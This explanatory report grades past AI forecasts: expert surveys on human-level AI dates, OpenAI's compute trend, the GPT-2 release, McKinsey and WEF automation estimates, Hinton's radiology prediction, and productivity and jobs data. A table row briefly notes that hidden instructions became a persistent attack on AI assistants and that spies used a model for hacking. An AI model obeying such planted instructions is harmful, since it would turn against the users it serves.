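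Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked a broader question at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Nobody can grade the five-year forecast, or the ten-year one due in 2028, because the survey had no list of all paid tasks to count.

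The survey also included four questions about possible events within about three years, such as the arrival of Level 4 cars. Of 157 experts, 41 gave a probability of 0% or 100% for at least one of these events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated such certainty as a sign of poor forecasting, since hardly anyone could be that sure without inside information.

The Metaculus and AI Index tournament looks more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.146. Its organisers developed 100 questions through interviews about what policymakers would find useful, according to *Measurement in AI Policy*. But the score is not directly comparable with the 0.21 for the 2016 survey, because the two groups did not answer the same questions at the same time. The tournament's score covered only questions that had resolved within about a year, and forecasting over that period mostly requires knowing what laboratories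 are already working on. Respondents to the 2016 survey had to look years ahead, and many were answering outside their own specialty.

### How the dates for human-level AI moved

Forecasts for HLMI hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023.

| Survey year | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
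| 2019 | 296 | 2060, with an easier definition | Not compared |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 survey's definition required machines to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than beat people at every task. That should have produced an earlier date, but it didn't. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people from the 2016 survey. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change in such a small group could be due to chance.

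ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and are the obvious explanation for the sudden change. Grace and colleagues also widened the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, but found that this made little difference. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less than the forecast for HLMI. The predicted dates for the 32 original tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

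The wording of the question still strongly affected the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked for dates gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years. Respondents also still predicted that full automation would come about 70 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have taken "automation" to mean actual adoption, despite being told to consider only feasibility, or that thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious.

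As of early 2026, the most recent forecast from a large survey of researchers was still 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when it released its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2047 forecast was therefore made before any of the mathematical results described above.

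Smaller, more recent surveys give earlier dates, but their respondents are different kinds of people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed forecasts from a group it describes as mostly junior AI professionals. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were largely accurate, and half of the group expected HLMI by 2030. However, accuracy about the next year's tests may be weak evidence for that longer forecast. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between researchers' dates for individual tasks and their dates for human-level AI.

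## Who foresaw language models and machine-made media?

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about machine-written essays, songs and Python programs. The best-known outlook reports of that year hardly mentioned them. Less than four years later OpenAI had GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose on almost any subject. GitHub's Copilot began writing code in 2021, and by the end of 2022 anyone could generate a picture by typing a sentence.

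### What the 2016 outlook reports expected

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel looked ahead to 2030 and expected self-driving cars, delivery drones, better medical diagnosis and devices to help old people at home. For language, it expected better translation and systems that could hold a dialogue. The pages of its report on research, education, work and entertainment contain no forecast of a general program that writes text and code or makes pictures on request.

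The gap is clearest in education. The panel noted that software already helped to grade essays in standardised tests and expected automated tutors to spread, but it did not discuss students using software to write the essays. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT about five weeks after its release, partly out of concern that students would use it this way.

The panel came closest in its predictions about entertainment. It expected tools that would make it easier for amateurs to compose music or choreograph a dance with an avatar, and it wrote of the "democratization and proliferation of AI-created media". It also mentioned WordsEye, a program that turned written descriptions into 3D scenes. But elsewhere it thought people would concentrate on what machines did less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression".

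The panel thought older forms of AI would return as researchers ran into the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone. Some did, as when language models use proof-checking software, but most of the progress came from larger neural networks. The panel also expected techniques to improve gradually. That was roughly right about the research, since OpenAI published a new GPT model every year from 2018 to 2020, though ChatGPT seemed sudden to the public.

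*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, set out the White House's outlook. The council described traffic management, drones, digital tutors and software that tracks whales from tourists' photographs. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". If that means 20 years, the forecast runs until 2036.

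The council did better when it asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was getting closer. They suggested a single method that could replace several specialised ones, and "transfer learning", in which a model trained for one task quickly learns others. The council's example was a translation model applying its knowledge to "writing poetry in Russian". Language models reached both milestones within a few years. The council also warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to follow. In 2023 OpenAI cited competition as one reason for not disclosing the size of GPT-4 or the computing power used to train it.

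In fairness to both groups, Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, until June 2017. But there were earlier signs. By 2014 researchers could generate images with two competing networks, and in 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, showed a small network imitating Shakespeare and computer code. The results were mostly nonsense, so a forecaster would have had to judge how fast they would improve.

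### OpenAI's trend in computing power

All these applications required compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated this number for well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail.

Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations directly. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, OpenAI multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. When it couldn't count directly, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their maximum speed. The two methods agreed to within about 10% for AlexNet, though OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three.

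OpenAI then plotted the estimates on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, and fitted a line to the results since 2012. The slope gives the doubling time:

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{t/3.4}$$

Here C₀ is the compute at the start and t is the number of months since then. OpenAI's original post gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, as AI Impacts recorded, and OpenAI later changed it to 3.4. OpenAI found that compute grew 300,000 times, or about 18 doublings, in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017.

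OpenAI warned against assuming that the growth would soon stop and said people should prepare for systems far beyond those of the day, but it did not outright predict that the growth would continue. The table shows how compute would have grown if it had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlexNet onwards. The actual figures are Epoch AI's estimates, including the one for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026.

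| Model | Published | Operations in training | Operations at OpenAI's rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | Starting point | None |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 1.3 times |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 210 times |
| Google's PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁷ | About 2,400 times |
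| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10³¹ | About 35,000 times |

The trend line fits very well until 2016 but very badly after that. The 2021 post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it, and that compute had less than doubled in the three years from 2018. The trend may have ended earlier. OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, but Epoch AI's estimate is more than 200 times lower. On Epoch AI's figures, no model used more compute than Google's translation system for the next 19 months.

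Cost caused the slowdown. *On AI and Compute* reports Ryan Carey's point that the compute a dollar could buy was growing far more slowly than the compute in the largest projects, so most of the growth came from higher spending. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If a run needed $5 million of hardware in 2018 and chips gave 50% more performance per dollar each year, then at the growth rate OpenAI reported, a single run would have needed that entire annual budget by about 2024.

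In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (December 2018), Garfinkel pointed out that people could easily read the same data as a reason to expect powerful AI later rather than sooner. If recent progress had depended on a spending spree that couldn't last, it might slow when the spree ended. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser also concluded that the growth rate could not last for long.

Those who doubted OpenAI's trend line were right about the rate, but growth didn't stop. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. OpenAI's line, taken literally, would have been badly wrong within three years, but compute still grew a further thousandfold after GPT-3.

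OpenAI's chart also left out improvements in methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. If language models improved at the same rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would be equivalent to about eightfold growth without efficiency gains. That is much closer to OpenAI's original figure of roughly tenfold a year, although image recognition may be a poor guide to language.

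### The case that general AI might be near

In 2018, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both used the compute trend to argue that general AI might arrive soon. In a conference talk that November, Sutskever reviewed six years of progress in vision, translation, games and robotics, all from similar neural networks, and concluded that people should take near-term general AI seriously as a possibility.

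Nobody can grade a claim that something is possible, since it stays true even if the thing never happens. OpenAI, like other laboratories, also stood to gain from making the claim. Still, the claim was useful. OpenAI's leaders had noticed that one general method kept working as they gave it more compute, and they bet the company's research on it, whereas the outlook reports had treated each application as a separate project.

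### GPT-2 and the fear of machine-written text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model on text from about eight million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts.

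Critics said OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention and making it harder for other researchers to check its work. OpenAI replied that laboratories needed to practise handling risky releases before models became more capable. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full-size GPT-2 probably doesn't explain why so little happened. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released it, and no wave of fake news followed. GPT-2's text often drifted off topic or contradicted itself, so a propagandist would have had to discard much of it, and paying people to write was simpler.

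OpenAI's forecast about GPT-2 was wrong for that model, but it correctly identified how people would misuse later models about four years afterward. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, counted 49 sites filled with AI-written articles in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns from using its models, though none had reached many more people by using them.

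### A five-year list of threats

Twenty-six researchers, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. They considered attacks that could become possible with existing AI, or AI plausible within five years, if defences did not improve. The report is therefore partly a scenario, and the fairest test is whether attackers could carry out these attacks by February 2023. The table also shows whether such attacks were common by then.

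| Threat | Possible by February 2023? | Common by then? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fraud and phishing messages | Yes | No good evidence | Criminals took up language models |
| Automated hacking | Partly | No | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that state-backed spies had used its model for most of the work in a campaign |
| Tricking or corrupting other people's AI systems | Yes | Mostly in research | Hidden instructions became a persistent problem for AI assistants |
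| Drones and robots as weapons | Partly | Yes, but usually with human pilots | Both sides in Ukraine added automatic guidance |
| Government surveillance of dissenters | Yes | Yes, notably in Xinjiang | It continued |
| Faked video and audio of real people | Yes | Yes for pornography, rarely in politics | A robocall imitated President Biden's voice in 2024 |
| Automated propaganda | Yes | No good evidence | Several campaigns used language models, with little reach |

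Five of the seven predictions were right about what AI would be able to do, and two were partly right. Some were easy to make, because China was already using face recognition for surveillance in 2018 and faked celebrity pornography had appeared online a few months before publication. The predictions were much less accurate about how common these uses would become. Criminals already had cheap methods that worked, so they had little reason to change until the new tools were easy to use. Better defences may also have prevented some attacks, but there is no way to tell how many.

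*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted machine-made media when the 2016 outlook reports did not, partly because it started from a different kind of evidence. It printed a row of computer-generated faces from 2014 to 2017, which went from grey smudges to nearly photographic. Four months earlier, Gartner had similarly predicted that fakes would outpace detection. Brundage and colleagues also considered how AI changes attacks in general, such as by making them cheaper to repeat and harder to trace, before they listed particular threats.

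### Dates from laboratory and platform leaders

In 2011 Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023 Legg again gave even odds by 2028. Legg has said that the forecast was based on the long-run growth of computing power and data. The 2028 date has not yet passed, and whether or not human-level AI arrives by then, that result alone won't show whether even odds were a good estimate. In 2016 the average researcher's even-odds date was 2061, 33 years later than Legg's.

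Mark Zuckerberg made a more modest forecast in April 2018, when he told the US Senate he was "optimistic" that within five to ten years Facebook would have AI tools that could grasp "some of the nuances" of hate speech and flag it more accurately. He was right about the capability, which arrived at the early end of that range. In August 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could apply a content policy about as well as moderators with light training, though not as well as experienced ones.

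How well Facebook itself detected hate speech is harder to establish. By late 2020 it said that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found about 97% before any user complained, up from 38% in early 2018. But that figure leaves out the hate speech it failed to remove. Internal estimates that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 suggested that automated removals covered only 3–5% of views of hate speech. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would stop scanning for less serious violations, because its filters removed too many harmless posts.

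### Why a trend gave better warning than a list

People who list future applications usually start with existing products and imagine better ones. The One Hundred Year Study panel believed that every application needed "years of focused research", so it had no reason to expect one system that could draft a letter, fix a program and translate a poem. Because all of these tasks use compute, someone who followed trends in compute could expect large changes without guessing which application would come first.

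But nothing in the compute chart suggested that the change would come in language. The top entry was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. GPT-1, which OpenAI released the following month, used about a thirty-sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for AlphaGo Zero, so a reader looking for the next major advance among the largest training runs would have overlooked it.

To forecast capabilities, people also needed to know what extra compute would buy. Researchers at Baidu supplied part of the answer in December 2017, when they showed that errors in translation, speech and image recognition fell along smooth curves as training data grew. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found a similar rule for language models:

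$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, and C is the compute, used as efficiently as possible. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). This gave OpenAI a reason to pay for GPT-3 before it knew exactly what the model would be able to do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts compute trends and these scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs with "genuine predictive signal". They work best for the quantity they measure. An 11% lower loss does not show which jobs a model can do, and in 2020 nobody had a formula for predicting when a language model would write a good history essay. Forecasters still had to predict such abilities by judgement, as in the 2016 reports.

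## Did AI replace workers and raise output on schedule?

AI has not replaced workers on the scale that the boldest forecasters of the late 2010s predicted, and its effect on economic growth is still hard to see in official figures. Forecasters who gave early dates for mass job losses have mostly been wrong or are about to be. The consultancy McKinsey, which built the most detailed model of the period, expected employers to take decades to automate work, which looks sensible so far. But it wrongly predicted that machines would not understand language as well as an ordinary person until at least 2027.

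### How McKinsey dated the automation of work

In January 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, published *A Future That Works*. In its central scenario, machines would do half of the world's work activities by 2055, though this could happen up to 20 years earlier or later.

McKinsey split about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and assessed those rather than whole jobs. A shop assistant, for example, greets customers, answers questions about products, takes payments and tidies the shelves. For each activity, McKinsey judged how well a machine would need to perform on 18 capabilities, such as understanding language, recognising patterns and handling small objects. The required level could be that of a median worker or of someone in the top quarter.

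Experts then estimated when machines would reach each level. An activity can be automated only once the last of the capabilities it needs has arrived:

$$T = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k)$$

T is the year the activity becomes automatable, and each t is the year machines acquire one of the k capabilities. If machines can discuss shoes with a customer in 2023 but can't fetch the right pair until 2035, an activity that requires both becomes automatable only in 2035.

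McKinsey then allowed for further delays. Engineers have to turn a laboratory result into a product, and the product has to cost less than the wages of the people it would replace. Reaching that price takes longer where wages are low. Even then, companies adopt the product gradually. The earlier technologies McKinsey looked at took 8 to 28 years to go from first sale to nearly full adoption.

This scenario separates capability from deployment much more clearly than most forecasts of the time. But its 40-year range starts around 2035, so nobody can call it wrong before the 2070s.

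### Why half of work hours is not half of jobs

McKinsey thought that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations, but press reports often treated its 50% figure as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear. That figure covers only the activities people did in 2016, not work invented later.

A simple formula shows how far apart the two ideas can be. If machines take over a share a of the hours needed for today's work, and the amount of work people want done grows by a fraction g, then

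$$\frac{\text{jobs afterwards}}{\text{jobs before}} = (1 - a)(1 + g)$$

If machines take over half of all working hours and demand for output doubles, employment stays the same. To double between 2017 and the early 2050s, demand would have to grow by only about 2% a year, an ordinary rate of economic growth. Automation at that speed need not reduce the total number of jobs, but it could still hurt many workers, because the new work may require different people in different places.

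Speed therefore matters a great deal, and McKinsey's dates have moved closer.

### How McKinsey's dates moved

McKinsey is a rare forecaster because it has published new versions of the same estimates, so readers can compare its assumptions over time.

| Estimate | 2017 | 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work time that existing technology could automate | About 50% | 60–70% | 57% in the US, 58% in ten European countries, on cautious assumptions |
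| Earliest date for median human language understanding | 2027 | 2023 | Passed |
| Half of work time automated | 2035–2070, midpoint about 2053 | 2030–2060, midpoint 2045 | By 2035, US only |

The 2017 dates in the table come from McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (June 2023), so the midpoint differs slightly from the rounder 2055 in the original 2017 report.

The language forecast was the clearest error. If McKinsey was right that machines reached the median human level in 2023, they took six years instead of the forecast minimum of ten, a delay ratio of 0.6 or less. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 similarly overestimated how long machines would take to write essays and code. Language mattered so much in the model because McKinsey estimated that about 40% of work activities require at least a median understanding of it.

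Correcting the error also changed which workers looked most exposed to automation. In 2017, McKinsey estimated that decision-making and collaboration had the lowest potential for automation. By 2023, its estimate had risen by 34 percentage points for applying expertise and from 16% to 49% for managing and developing staff. Its estimates for physical work changed much less.

The share of work that technology could automate appears to fall after 2023 because the scenario changed. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) used the slower of McKinsey's two sets of expert estimates, which put the share at 57% of US work hours, 44% by software and 13% by robots. According to a note, the faster set still gives 60–70% worldwide. A European study with the same title (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2026) also used the slower set.

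Even so, 57% is not far above McKinsey's estimate of about 50% for the technology of 2017, when no machine could hold a conversation or write a useful program. Language models may have added surprisingly little, but it seems more likely that the original estimate was too high. McKinsey counted anything that somebody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, and a demonstration can look much closer to a finished product than it is, as the carmakers found.

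The most recent estimate, reported in *McKinsey*, a Fortune article by Estrada (2026), is that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035. This date can't be compared directly with the worldwide midpoint of 2045, because automation becomes profitable sooner in a country with high wages. For demand to double in the nine years from 2026 to 2035, it would have to grow by about 8% a year, roughly four times the usual US rate.

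McKinsey nevertheless expects few people to lose their occupations. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million), or around 7% of those in work, may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. They also think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. These estimates are consistent only if most of the freed hours go into new tasks, often within the same job. Ramírez and colleagues expect over 70% of workers to spend more than 15% of their time on new tasks. No country has reorganised work that quickly, so this assumption is probably the weakest part of the newer forecast.

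### Forecasts with earlier deadlines

Several other organisations gave dates that have already passed or soon will.

The World Economic Forum surveyed personnel chiefs at 371 large employers for *The Future of Jobs* (2016), which forecast that 15 large economies would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million between 2015 and 2020, a net loss of 5.1 million. Those economies had about 1.86 billion workers, so the predicted loss was less than 0.3% of jobs over five years. Like Gartner's jobs forecast, this one can't be graded, because the pandemic's effect on employment in 2020 would hide so small a change. The forecast also covered causes other than AI, such as ageing populations.

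Two years later, the Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* became widely known for claiming that machines might displace 75 million jobs by 2022 while 133 million new roles emerged. The Forum got these figures by extending the plans of the companies it surveyed to large employers in general. Nobody counts the jobs created and destroyed by a "shift in the division of labour", so these forecasts can't be checked either.

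The same report contained a forecast that got less attention but is much better for testing against results. Companies said machines did 29% of their task hours in 2018 and expected this to reach 42% by 2022. When the Forum asked again for its 2023 report, companies put the share at 34%, a rise of five percentage points instead of 13. The companies in the two surveys weren't identical and the questions differed slightly, but the gap is wide enough to call the forecast wrong. The employers were predicting their own behaviour and controlled their own budgets, yet they expected more than twice as much change as the later survey found.

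Employers were also slow to lower their forecasts for automation. In 2020 they expected machines to do 47% of tasks by 2025. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, they expected 42% by 2027.

Forrester forecast in September 2016 that AI systems would eliminate 6% of US jobs, or nearly 9 million, by 2021, beginning with customer service and later affecting truck and taxi drivers. The forecast was wrong. US payrolls were larger at the end of 2021 than in 2016, despite the pandemic, though new jobs could have hidden losses to AI. Customer service is a fairer test because Forrester expected the losses to start there. The US had about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2021, slightly more than in 2016. Driverless trucks had not replaced drivers in any significant number either.

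Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, told CNBC in April 2017 that robots would probably replace half of all jobs within a decade. His book *AI Superpowers* (2018) was more careful, estimating that machines would be technically able to do 40–50% of US jobs within 10 to 20 years. That estimate is only about capability and may still prove right. The CNBC prediction has only months left, and the International Labour Organization put world unemployment at about 4.9% in 2025, so half of all jobs would have to disappear almost at once for it to come true.

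The accounting firm PwC forecast in *Sizing the Prize* (2017) that AI could add "up to $15.7 trillion" to the world economy in 2030, making it as much as 14% larger than it would otherwise have been. As with Gartner's blockchain forecast and Waymo's order for Jaguars, the words "up to" mean that any smaller number would also fit. The forecast is also hard to check because nobody will ever observe the world economy of 2030 without AI.

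An extra 14% over 13 years means about one extra percentage point of growth a year. The world economy grew by a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, slightly less than its average in the two decades before the pandemic. There is no sign of an extra point so far, though AI could have prevented a worse slowdown, or most of the gain could come in the last few years of the decade.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) provides a way to see what PwC's figure would require. Acemoglu estimated the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks:

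$$\text{gain} \approx 0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks and cut the cost of each by 14.4%, for a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years. PwC attributed $6.6 trillion of its total, about 6% of world output, to higher productivity, and the rest mostly to people buying better products. With Acemoglu's cost saving, a 6% gain would require AI to affect about 40% of all tasks. His 4.6% now looks low, since it relied on what AI could do around 2023. But reaching 40% by 2030 would require people to change how they work very quickly, so bigger savings per task would be a more likely way to reach PwC's figure.

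| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 economies | 2016 | 2020 | Not gradable |
| Forrester | AI eliminates 6% of US jobs | 2016 | 2021 | Wrong |
| McKinsey | Half of work activities automated | 2017 | 2055, give or take 20 years | Not yet due |
| Kai-Fu Lee | Robots replace half of all jobs | 2017 | 2027 | Not yet due, almost certainly wrong |
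| PwC | AI adds "up to $15.7 trillion" to world output | 2017 | 2030 | Not gradable as worded |
| World Economic Forum | 75 million jobs displaced, 133 million created | 2018 | 2022 | Not gradable |
| World Economic Forum | Machines do 42% of task hours | 2018 | 2022 | Wrong |

### Radiologists

The best-known forecast about a single occupation came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create deep learning. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He called it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

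The prediction about radiology included a claim about AI's skill and implied another about jobs. Reading scans seemed an ideal task for the image-recognition software of the time. Hospitals had millions of digital images, often with a known diagnosis, and a neural network could learn from more of them than any doctor would see in a lifetime.

The claim about skill was wrong for 2021 but is now partly right. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 AI tools for radiology, about three quarters of the AI medical devices on its list. Most of these tools do one thing, such as flagging a possible stroke or measuring a nodule. Authorisation doesn't show that a tool outperforms a specialist, because it usually means only that the tool is about as safe and effective as an existing one.

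The strongest evidence in Hinton's favour comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or a system in which AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist then read most of the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with AI marking suspicious areas. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. Final results in early 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in that group. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can do the work of two, but it doesn't show that AI can work alone, because at least one radiologist looked at every scan.

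In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested whether an AI tool's predictions helped radiologists read chest X-rays. The tool was more accurate than most of the radiologists in the experiment, yet radiologists who saw its predictions did no better on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated their own judgement as though it were independent of them. A hospital that buys an accurate tool may therefore get little benefit from it.

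General-purpose models were much weaker on difficult cases until recently. On a set of 50 hard cases called Radiology's Last Exam, qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly in September 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 diagnosed 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 reached 51%, ahead of trainee radiologists, who scored 45%. Models are improving so quickly that results from 2025 are a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026.

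The implied forecast about jobs was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025 and that the field's vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or nearly 10% more after inflation. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Yee and colleagues cite a projection that the number of US radiologists will grow by 26% over 30 years.

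Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have worsened a shortage. American hospitals train more than 1,000 radiologists a year, so a five-year halt would have kept over 5,000 people out of a profession of about 37,500.

The formula for jobs helps to explain why demand for radiologists held up. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans, teaching and doing procedures. If AI halved the time spent on interpretation, it would save 18% of a radiologist's working time, and a 22% rise in the number of scans would use up that saving. Faster and cheaper scanning also encourages doctors to order more scans. The law and insurance also generally require a doctor to sign the report and take responsibility for it.

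Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his 2016 remark had been too broad. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. That is a reasonable defence of his claim about AI's skill, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if better image analysis would leave them with too little to do.

AI could still replace workers, particularly in routine work. In 2022, European regulators approved a system that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. If regulators approve such systems for harder scans, the share of radiologists' hours saved could grow faster than demand for scans.

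### How many companies and workers use AI

Estimates of AI use in 2026 vary widely. According to Census Bureau figures in "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (Fortune, December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing do. Johansson and colleagues report that nearly 90% of companies use it regularly.

Both figures can be true, because they describe different companies. The Census Bureau samples businesses of every size, and most American businesses are small, so a restaurant with six staff counts as much as a bank. McKinsey surveys managers who choose to respond, many of them at large companies, and counts a company as using AI if even one department does. The wording of the question also affects the result. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. When it began asking about any business function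 in late 2025, the reported rate rose from about 10% to about 17%, although businesses' actual use of AI had hardly changed.

This makes another of McKinsey's forecasts hard to grade. In 2018 it predicted that about 70% of companies would have adopted some form of AI by 2030. According to its own surveys, adoption has already reached that level, but according to the Census figures it is still far lower, at least in the US.

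Many individual workers use AI, but often only lightly. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily.

The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit has stopped growing for now. It was 37% in McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), about the same as the year before. Even a very small effect counts toward this figure, and managers who have spent heavily on AI have a reason to find one.

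Johansson and colleagues suggest that companies gain little because they add AI to single tasks and leave the rest of the process alone. Suppose a contract takes ten days to complete, including one day of drafting. If software drafts it instantly, the contract still spends nine days waiting for lawyers and managers. Redesigning the process would save more time, but it takes longer and means changing people's jobs. Competition also limits profits, since a company whose rivals have the same software may have to pass its savings on to customers.

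### What has happened to jobs and productivity

AI makes some people more productive in experiments and individual workplaces. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and new or less skilled agents improved by about twice as much.

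Across a whole economy the gains are much smaller, because many people don't use AI and most users save only a little time. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and their colleagues used an August 2025 survey to estimate that generative AI saved about 1.6% of all US work hours. In McKinsey's scenarios for Europe, as Johansson and colleagues describe them, 15–25% of current work hours are automated by 2030. McKinsey's figure also includes robots and older software, so the two aren't directly comparable, but AI use would still have to increase very quickly for the scenarios to come true.

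McKinsey's dollar figures are also easy to mistake for economic output. Johansson and colleagues put the value of automation in ten European countries at up to $1.9 trillion in 2030, which they calculate by multiplying the hours of work that machines take over by the wages paid for those hours. They don't subtract the running cost of the machines or assume that workers do anything useful with the time saved. If software saves an employee an hour a day and the employee does no other work in that hour, the hour's wage is still included in the total even though output hasn't risen.

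US labour productivity grew by about 2% a year from the end of 2019 to 2025, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but close to its average since 1947. AI may have caused some of the improvement, though the improvement began before many companies used language models. Building data centres also added to US growth in 2025, but that growth came from spending on AI rather than from using it to produce more.

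The evidence on jobs is mixed, and most of it predates the most capable AI agents. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists and programmers, to official records. It found no effect on pay or hours, and ruled out an average change of more than about 1%. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found in October 2025 that the mix of US occupations was not changing much faster than it had in earlier periods of new technology.

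Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The comparison allowed for problems that affected a whole company, such as falling sales, but it can't fully exclude other causes. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and rising interest rates hit them hard around when ChatGPT appeared.

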